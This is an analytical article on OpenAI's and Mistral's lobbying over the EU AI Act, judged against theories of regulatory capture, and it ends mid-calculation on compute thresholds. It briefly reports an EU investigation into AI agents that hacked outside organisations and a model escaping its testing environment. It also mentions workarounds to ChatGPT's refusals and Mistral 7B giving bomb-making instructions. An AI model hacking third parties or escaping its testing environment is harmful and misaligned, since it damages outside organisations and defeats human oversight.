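# OpenAI's and Mistral's lobbying on the EU AI Act and the regulatory capture debate

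## The capture objection and the rules the firms were fighting over

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. AI companies lobbied over its wording for much of the time until it entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made requests to EU officials in 2022 and 2023. In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the French government tried to keep large AI models out of the law's binding rules. Both episodes bear on a common objection to warnings about AI catastrophe, that the big AI firms want strict rules because they shut out competitors.

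OpenAI's conduct in the spring of 2023 looks like evidence for the capture objection and then, a month later, like evidence against it. On 16 May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above a capability threshold (American Bankruptcy Institute, *OpenAI CEO calls on Government to Regulate AI*). He wanted a government agency to issue the licences, with the power to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". On 20 June, TIME published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), based on Commission documents he had obtained through freedom of information requests. The documents showed that OpenAI had asked for changes to the AI Act that would reduce its own regulatory burden.

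### Two kinds of capture

In its simplest form the capture objection runs like this. A licence, a safety audit or a documentation duty costs roughly the same whether the firm that has to meet it earns billions or nothing yet. OpenAI can pay. A start-up perhaps can't, and so the market leader gains from rules that look like a burden on it. On this account the talk of catastrophe is a sales pitch for the rules. (The account could be right about the motive and the warnings could still be true. A lock salesman isn't wrong about burglars.)

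The problem is known as regulatory capture, which means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The version in the objection goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His central thesis in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

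Stigler began with US oil import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He reasoned that refiners did not ask for the cash because every newcomer to refining would have claimed a share. An industry with enough political power would therefore prefer control over who may enter, and Stigler gave examples of regulators who supplied it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938, and the federal insurer of bank deposits had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

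This is entry-barrier capture: established firms seek demanding rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Altman's licensing agency would fit this pattern, since a public body would decide who may build the most capable models. The AI Act contains no such licence, so in Europe the argument has to rest on the cost of compliance. The economist W. Kip Viscusi made a similar argument in 1992 about US workplace limits on cotton dust. The large firms had already paid to comply and no longer asked for changes, and Viscusi presumed this was because the same expense now hindered newcomers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the passage as an example of capture diagnosed too quickly. A rule can also survive through inertia or because the public likes it.

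Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both at Harvard, use the term corrosive capture for the opposite danger, in which firms use their influence to weaken, delay or remove rules that bind them. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they say this is probably now considerably more common than industry efforts to expand regulation. This may be partly because firms find it easier to agree on lower costs for everyone than on a barrier that helps some of them and hurts the rest. The AI Act created new regulation, and according to a 2021 assessment of Stigler's legacy in ProMarket, capture theory doesn't explain well how regulation begins, because industries have opposed new rules too often for those cases to be exceptions.

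Each theory makes a fairly definite prediction about what a firm will request in private. An established AI company seeking an entry barrier would press officials to impose demanding duties on every developer, such as approval before release and expensive outside tests, with no relief for small companies or open-source models (models published for anyone to use and modify). It would oppose loopholes even where it could use them itself. A company engaged in corrosive capture would ask for a narrower scope, self-assessment, voluntary codes, later deadlines, or the transfer of its duties to its customers.

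Speeches are poor evidence for either theory, because a firm can praise regulation in general under both. Carpenter and Moss retell a case that combines the two. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early US federal regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A company that followed this advice would publicly ask for a regulator while privately seeking weak rules.

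The test is also less useful for a newcomer. If strict rules shut out small firms, small firms have reason to oppose them, so a request for lighter rules from a company like Mistral fits either theory.

Even a clear request doesn't prove that capture took place. Carpenter and Moss say that anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong. They must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that a firm had a motive or came out ahead isn't enough. Olney's letter is candid, but it records one lawyer's expectations of the Commission and doesn't show what the Commission did.

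A request to narrow a draft law counts as corrosive capture only if the broader draft would have served the public better. This first requirement is hard to apply to the AI Act because reasonable people disagreed about whether the broader draft was better. OpenAI and Mistral were also lobbying over a bill, and Carpenter and Moss add that a weakening by elected lawmakers is less likely to qualify than one by an agency, which acts without the express sanction of voters.

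### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of practices, among them harmful manipulation and certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act lists the others by area of use, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, called the provider, must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter transparency duties, and most other AI software carries hardly any duties.

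The 2021 proposal tied the duties to a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions and marketing. A program that screens CVs has such a purpose, but GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, did not, because customers could use it to build products that wrote poems, drafted exam questions or ranked job applicants.

The AI Act had to assign responsibility for high-risk uses. The customer knows the use but cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The model's maker can do both but does not know what thousands of customers will do with it. Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on the company that applies AI to a high-risk use, and OpenAI took a similar position in its White Paper, a seven-page document it sent to EU officials in September 2022. Perrigo adds that the companies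 building general-purpose systems are often the larger ones. A rule that spares them can therefore push costs onto smaller firms downstream without raising any barrier to rival model makers, so the entry-barrier theory does not obviously explain why the companies asked for it.

Lawmakers changed their answer several times. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and then the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on it. Representatives of all three institutions settle the differences in closed negotiations called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result before it becomes law.

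| Text | Treatment of models with no fixed purpose |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No separate rules. Duties follow the intended purpose of a system. |
| French Council presidency text, May and June 2022 | Providers of general-purpose systems that may serve high-risk uses must meet part of the high-risk requirements themselves. |
| Council position, December 2022 | Keeps that principle, but the duties wait for a later Commission act to adapt them. A provider that in good faith rules out all high-risk uses is exempt. |
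| Parliament position, 14 June 2023 | New Article 28b for foundation models, whatever their use: risk assessment and mitigation, data governance, documentation, registration. Generative models also need safeguards against illegal content and a summary of copyrighted training data. |
| Final law, 2024 | Articles 51 to 55: basic duties for all general-purpose AI models, with a stricter tier for models that pose systemic risk. Partial exemption for open-source models. |

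The table attributes one of the stricter texts to France. France held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022, and about eighteen months later it was the leading government behind a non-paper (an informal position document) against binding rules for foundation models. Perrigo's article, published six days after Parliament's vote, refers to Parliament's position as the "final text", but the trilogues were still to come, and they replaced Article 28b.

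The rules that replaced it work in two steps. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

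Article 51 sets up the systemic-risk tier. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also place a model in the tier on other grounds. Article 52 requires a provider whose model exceeds that threshold to notify the Commission, but lets it argue that the model does not belong in the tier. Under Article 55, providers of models in the tier have to test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The open-source exemption does not cover models in this tier.

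Under this scheme, a small developer mostly has paperwork to do, and the expensive duties fall on whoever pays for the largest training runs. This is close to the reverse of the flat cost that the capture objection assumes, though a start-up that reaches the frontier will face the upper tier's duties too. Stigler expected politics to somewhat favor small firms. When the US government allotted oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have more political influence than their share of output would suggest.

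### The law in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though the 2024 text gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by that date. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, for both the basic duties and the additional ones for systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

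The AI Office began using these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how they had changed their safety practices in response.

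The high-risk rules, by contrast, have been postponed. Most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down in late April 2026 but soon resumed, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

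The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement on the vote and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material. None of the changes the Council lists affects the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The high-risk requirements, which OpenAI did not want applied to GPT-3 in 2022, will not apply to anyone for another year.

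## OpenAI's requests to EU officials, 2022 to 2023

### Two meetings and a White Paper

On 16 June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels, one day after the date on the French presidency's text on general-purpose systems. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained, the employees "were concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". A Commission source told him that officials left the meeting thinking that OpenAI, like the big technology companies, feared overregulation. The employees did not ask outright for lighter rules, and the source said that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

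OpenAI had been in contact with the Commission before. In May 2023, Margarida da Silva filed a request for documents, *Exchanges with OpenAI*, which eventually produced records of a meeting on 13 April 2022 and another in San Francisco. The Commission also released two files that look like OpenAI's replies to public consultations on AI.

OpenAI sent its White Paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, and TIME later published it in full. On 31 March 2023 the company met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An OpenAI employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", meaning that the company releases a model and adjusts it as people use it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct the model to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points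 out that researchers had found ways around such refusals.

In Perrigo's account, OpenAI did not ask for a change to a particular clause at either meeting. Almost all the evidence of what it wanted from the AI Act is therefore in the White Paper.

### What the White Paper asked for

OpenAI opens the White Paper by praising the AI Act and acknowledging that AI needs oversight "beyond industry alone", then makes four requests.

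The first request concerned an exemption in the French text. Article 4c(1) exempted the provider of a general-purpose system from the high-risk requirements if it had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. Article 4c(2) withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed that it qualified under the first paragraph but worried about the second. Because it continually studied misuse, it could hardly claim to have no reason to expect any, while a company that never looked for misuse could honestly make that claim. OpenAI warned that the clause might encourage providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks".

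OpenAI asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c(2) and to exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against the risks it found.

The complaint about the drafting seems partly right, because a rule that depends on what a company knows penalizes companies that look for misuse. But lawmakers could have fixed this by basing the rule on what a provider ought to know, which would have kept the pressure on OpenAI. Under OpenAI's proposed wording, a provider could expect misuse, take reasonable steps against it and still be exempt from the high-risk duties. The wording also doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check the assessments.

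That wording may have favored companies that sell access to a model over companies that publish one. This is an inference, because the White Paper does not discuss published models. OpenAI explained that it could supervise customers because they reached GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a controlled connection to OpenAI's own service. It could review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can forbid high-risk uses in a licence and study misuse, but it can't watch its users or cut them off. Such a developer might or might not have met the third condition, depending on what a regulator considered reasonable in its position.

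This is the closest the White Paper comes to an entry barrier, but it is weak evidence of one. Article 4c(2) would have been hard on the same developer, which would also have had reason to expect misuse. Most such developers would probably have been no worse off under OpenAI's wording than under the French text, even if OpenAI's wording helped OpenAI more.

OpenAI's second request concerned an April 2022 draft report from Parliament's committees. The report proposed a new entry in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, for systems that generate text a reader would wrongly take for authentic human writing, and for systems that make audio or video misleadingly imitating real people. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E could both produce such content, so OpenAI feared that both would become high-risk however customers used them. It asked lawmakers to leave the entry out and rely on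 Article 52, which dealt with the disclosure of AI-generated content. OpenAI added that lawmakers could amend that article if they thought it too weak, and suggested watermarks or a way to confirm that a provider's system had made a given item.

OpenAI's third request concerned updates to high-risk systems. The draft AI Act required these systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and to repeat it after every "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that improve safety or reduce risk, as long as the provider did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm was discovered later, the provider would have to withdraw the change and complete a new assessment before reintroducing it. OpenAI gave the example of hate speech, which changes as new social movements appear and may require quick corrections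 to a system.

Under the draft, providers would carry out the check themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, although Perrigo describes it as a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that the duty might not apply to a general-purpose provider at all. It was concerned about high-risk applications that it or its customers might build.

The last request would have narrowed the Annex III entries on education and employment. The employment entry covered systems for "advertising vacancies", and one OpenAI customer was using GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. The education entry covered "assessing students", which a strict reader might extend to software that drafts test questions for a teacher to select and edit. OpenAI asked for the entries to focus on uses with "a material impact on a person's employment or educational opportunities"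 and supplied replacement wording. That wording does not mention software that allocates tasks to workers, which the Commission's entry had covered and the White Paper does not discuss.

### What OpenAI accepted

The headlines left out the White Paper's concessions. OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or if employers rely on it as a primary input to them. It said that it would not support the use of GPT-3 to determine who is eligible for a job. It also expected new high-risk uses to emerge and backed a fast procedure for adding them to Annex III. (In the same paragraph it welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission remove entries, so the list could have become shorter as well as longer.)

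OpenAI gave up little with these concessions, since its policies already ruled out most of the uses in question. Still, it would hardly have offered to speed up additions to the high-risk category if it had wanted to severely weaken that category.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Article 4c(2), so that a provider is exempt if it excludes high-risk uses, assesses misuse and mitigates it | No such exemption. Article 28b imposes duties on all foundation models. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the high-risk duties, and the original provider must help it with documentation and technical access. | No such exemption from the model duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 25 again makes the company that creates the high-risk use responsible. The original provider must cooperate,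 unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. |
| Drop the Annex III entry for content that falsely appears human or authentic, and rely on Article 52 | No such entry. Providers of generative foundation models must meet the transparency duties in Article 52(1). | No such entry. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way and deployers to disclose deepfakes. |
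| Spare safety updates a new conformity assessment | No exception for safety updates. A change does not count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the initial risk assessment. | No exception for safety updates. A change does not count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the initial conformity assessment. |
| Narrow the education and employment entries to uses with a material impact on people | "Advertising vacancies" becomes "placing targeted job advertisements". The entry on assessing students barely changes. Systems on the list are high-risk only if they pose a significant risk of harm. | Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people never qualify. |

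### Did the lobbying succeed?

Perrigo judged that OpenAI's effort "appears to have been a success". The outcome on the entry for human-seeming content matches OpenAI's request. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who reviewed the White Paper for TIME, said, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI's main worry was that general-purpose systems would be treated as high-risk by default, but neither Parliament's text nor the final law does this.

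Lawmakers did not adopt OpenAI's proposed exception for safety updates or its version of Article 4c. Parliament instead put a new set of duties on foundation models, which Perrigo calls a "smaller handful of requirements". In the amendments the European Union published, Article 28b lists seven duties for every foundation model and three more for generative ones. Developers would have had to involve independent experts in evaluating their models, run a quality management system and keep each model's technical documentation available for ten years, none of which OpenAI had requested.

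Perrigo's comparison also stopped at Parliament's text, which members adopted by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators later changed several provisions that mattered to OpenAI, and moved the education and employment entries closer to its position.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, told Perrigo that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Parliament's version, however, required a provider that considered its system harmless to notify the authorities and give reasons. The authorities then had three months to object, and a provider that misclassified its system and launched before the deadline faced a fine. Parliament had also extended the education entry to systems that "materially influence" admission decisions, whereas OpenAI's draft covered only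 systems that make those decisions.

Article 6(3) of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lets the provider make this judgement without waiting for an authority. The test, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", which resembles OpenAI's phrase about material impact. The exemption covers systems that improve work a person has already done or do preparatory work for an assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. Software that polishes a job description would probably have been outside the high-risk category even without the exemption, because the final employment entry no longer mentions advertising vacancies in general. Providers must still register systems they declare exempt, a requirement that the negotiators of the 2026 omnibus kept, according to CMS's *EU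 AI Act developments*.

OpenAI had proposed an alternative to the entry on human-seeming content, offering watermarking as an example of what Article 52 could require. Article 50 of the final law makes machine-readable marking compulsory. The omnibus deal gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add labels or technical markers, according to CMS. OpenAI avoided the much heavier high-risk duties, but its models' output is still regulated.

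Part of the Article 4c exemption survives in Article 25, which lets a provider avoid handing over documentation by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. The Commission seems wary of providers overusing this option. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* warns that providers cannot always rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions to keep a system out of the high-risk class. A similar concern lay behind the clause that OpenAI wanted to delete.

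### How much of this was OpenAI's doing?

A match between a request and a law does not show that the request changed the law. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for a similar division of duties, and trade associations held much the same position. The US government joined them in October 2022. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes its warning that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". Because so many others made the same case, the effect of OpenAI's seven pages is very hard to isolate.

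It is also unclear whether OpenAI's lobbying led to its clearest success, the removal of the entry on human-seeming content. OpenAI sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council, but the entry came from Parliament's committees, and Parliament left it out of its own text. OpenAI may have lobbied members of Parliament too, or officials may have passed the document on, but Perrigo's article does not show either. The entry was also so broad that it could have covered nearly any good text generator, so lawmakers might have dropped it without OpenAI's lobbying.

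By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the documents show that OpenAI acted deliberately but leave its effect uncertain. The case for influence is strongest on the education and employment exemption, where the wording is similar and the change came after the White Paper. Even there, lawmakers could have thought of sparing trivial uses from heavy duties without OpenAI's suggestion.

### The charge of saying one thing and asking for another

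Leufer criticized OpenAI's broader position as well as the individual clauses. "What they're saying is basically: trust us to self-regulate," he told Perrigo. He thought OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety work but refused as soon as anyone proposed making it a legal minimum. Chander thought OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used the public benefits of AI to mask a financial interest in weaker rules.

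An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the company's views. The spokesperson said OpenAI had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and had commented on the draft based on that experience. The spokesperson also said OpenAI supported the later decision to treat foundation models as a separate category. The claim that policymakers asked for its views is plausible, given the Commission source's complaint that OpenAI had not said what good regulation should look like. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can still lobby for its own interests when policymakers ask for its views.

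Leufer is right that the White Paper leaves control with OpenAI. It described OpenAI's own safeguards at length and then argued that the company's systems should not be high-risk by default. But "self-regulate" is slightly too strong for the Article 4c proposal. OpenAI offered to make misuse assessments and mitigation legal conditions of the exemption, so a provider that neglected them would have lost it. OpenAI was willing to write some of its practices into law, but only as a substitute for the high-risk duties.

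The White Paper may be consistent with Altman's Senate testimony. OpenAI wrote it two months before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman called for licences for models above a capability threshold. A company could believe both that GPT-3 was not dangerous enough for strict rules and that much more capable models would be. OpenAI hinted at this defence when it told TIME that it had since spoken publicly about "advancing capabilities".

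Altman's remarks in May 2023 make that defence harder to accept in full. In the same month as his testimony, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. By 26 May he had backed down and said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The threat may have been a bargaining move or a careless answer. Either way, the Act was by then a draft of a binding law with duties for the most capable models, and Altman was complaining publicly that OpenAI might find it too hard to obey. A company hoping that strict European rules would keep out its rivals had little reason to complain that the rules were too strict.

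### OpenAI and the AI Act since 2024

OpenAI has been more cooperative since the law took effect, at least in public. In September 2024 it joined the AI Pact, a set of voluntary, legally non-binding pledges to prepare for the AI Act before its duties applied. Signatories promised to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to be high-risk and improve their staff's understanding of AI.

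In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how model providers can comply with Articles 53 and 55. This was a larger commitment, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But the duties in those articles were about to bind OpenAI whether or not it signed. Signing also gave companies a recognized way to show compliance, so one that disliked the duties could still have good reason to sign.

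The public record of OpenAI's lobbying in these years is much thinner than the record for 2022. OpenAI representatives met Irish officials at a dinner in Galway in September 2024 and at a formal meeting in October. The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025) reports that the company wanted to promote its technology and understand how Ireland would enforce the AI Act. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has been on Germany's lobby register since April 2024, and the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows it updated its entry in August 2026. Neither source documents a request to change the AI Act.

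OpenAI's best-documented meeting at EU level was on 24 September 2025 with the office of Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition. It covered competition policy and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, not the AI Act. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*, the company wanted regulators to help keep AI markets competitive. OpenAI is an established firm compared with most AI start-ups, but in this meeting it spoke as a challenger to companies such as Google and had its own reasons to want low barriers to entry.

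## Mistral, Cédric O and the French push against binding rules for foundation models

### A former minister at a new company

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, researchers who had worked at Google and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They published the weights of their first models, so anyone could run and modify them. In December the company had 22 employees, but investors valued it at about $2 billion, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties*.

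Cédric O was also a co-founder of Mistral. He had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior minister, until May 2022. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the transcript of a hearing at which O testified under oath, says he held his shares through a consulting company and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024.

As a minister, O told a New York technology conference in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that made European rules differ from American ones, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying. The group also says that after he left office, the HATVP, the French authority on conflicts of interest, barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. French senators criticized his role at Mistral as a conflict of interest, and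 his shares reportedly earned him €23 million.

Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that the authority found a breach. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral put O in charge of its relations with the EU, so some of his work may have fallen outside the ban on lobbying. He also sat with Mensch on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI, which gave him access to the government without formally lobbying it.

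O denies that his views changed when he took a new job. When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested at the May 2026 hearing that his position had shifted, he replied that it had not changed at all and that the provisions he objected to had entered the draft only in September 2023. He could consistently want strict rules for risky uses of AI and none for the models themselves. He also said he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, even though they would burden his new company, which sells AI products for children's education.

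O's dates are harder to accept. The French presidency's text already put duties on general-purpose systems in spring 2022, around the time he left office. Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models in June 2023, and O was campaigning against the Act before the end of that month.

### The June letter and the November walkout

O initiated an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. About 150 European companies signed it in June 2023, arguing that the AI Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Mistral's three research founders were among the signatories, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023). The signatories accepted a duty of care in developing AI and labelling its output, but thought writing the duty into law would be bureaucratic.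 They wanted a body of experts that could adapt the rules as the technology changed, and warned that companies and investors might otherwise leave Europe.

Just over two months after Mistral's founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official to whom OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features in March. President Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the top of the French state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this remark as evidence that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. The remark is good evidence of access, but as quoted it doesn't mention the Act.

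The start-up Aleph Alpha played a similar role in Germany. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. Lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained show Aleph Alpha insisting that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government later took the same position. Meyer (2023) noted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the government had its own reasons to listen, since Aleph Alpha's investors included the industrial giants SAP and Bosch.

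In October some negotiators suggested a tiered approach, with stricter duties for "very capable" foundation models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Cédric O said in an interview that month that, depending on its final form, the Act "could kill Mistral" or allow it to grow.

The talks broke down on 10 November. France and Germany wanted the planned rules for foundation models withdrawn, arguing that they would hurt companies like Mistral. Parliament's representatives left the meeting together because Spain, which held the Council presidency, had no clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as they left he would have put the law's chance of passing at 0 or 10 percent. A few days later he put it at 50 percent. The negotiators had little time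 because Parliament faced elections the following June.

### Mensch's argument about engines

Mensch set out his objection within a week of the walkout. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a passage the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban malware and strengthen networks instead of regulating the language. He thought nothing in the behavior of foundation models justified treating them differently.

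Mensch had made a similar argument in October, soon after Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B. Users found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the competing models from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that a model should be able to answer anything, and that companies building applications with it should add the restrictions. He accepted that Mistral should give those companies the tools to do so.

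The comparison with C overlooks that a language model provides some of the knowledge and does some of the work. Someone who writes malware in C has to know how to write malware, whereas someone who asked Mistral 7B for bomb-making instructions needed no expertise. This difference weakens the claim that models are as neutral as programming languages, though it doesn't show that Mistral 7B was dangerous, since such instructions were available elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputed a related claim, that the law regulates no other product at the level of the model. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which on this view already makes the model a product.

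Critics also replied that application makers cannot fix faults in a model they did not build. Mistral's customers could retrain its open models, so Mensch had a better case than OpenAI would have had. But those customers could not inspect the training data. If the law left all testing to them, hundreds of small companies might each have to look for the same fault. An application maker's safeguards also do nothing about people who download the weights and run the model without those safeguards.

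Mensch answered that if regulators made application makers prove that their products worked safely, those companies would demand better models from developers. He called this "second order pressure" in a podcast interview summarized by TubeGraph. It could work for faults that customers notice and care about. It is less convincing for harms to third parties, because a customer whose own application is safe has little reason to pay for a model that is harder for others to misuse.

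### The non-paper of 18 November

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint non-paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The non-paper's central argument, which was close to Mensch's, was that AI's risks come from how people use it, so the law should not regulate the underlying technology. The three governments wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that companies offer for specific applications, and to cover the underlying models through codes of conduct.

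Italy, France and Germany called their proposal "mandatory self-regulation". In their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the only mandatory element is a model card, which describes how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. Their examples of what a card might contain included the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The governments set no standard for these results, so a developer could apparently have published poor ones and still complied.

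An AI governance body might write guidelines and check the model cards, and companies could report breaches to it. "No sanctions would be applied initially," the governments wrote, so a company that ignored the code would at first have faced bad publicity rather than a fine. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct reported breaches. Even then, the EU would have to analyze the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies before it set up a sanction system.

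Voss rejected the proposal on behalf of Parliament, which had voted for binding duties. According to Meyer, Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. Open Future's opinion piece *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), published ten days after the non-paper, called a failure to impose mandatory rules on foundation models a gross mistake.

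### The objection to two tiers

The governments also wrote that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models". This is puzzling if they wanted to protect small European companies, because the upper tier would have put the heaviest duties on the largest models, which were mostly American.

A rough calculation shows how far a company like Mistral was from the upper tier. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

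compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would therefore use 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the 10^25 threshold that negotiators chose in December. Mistral 7B, with a tenth as many parameters, would have needed about 238 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

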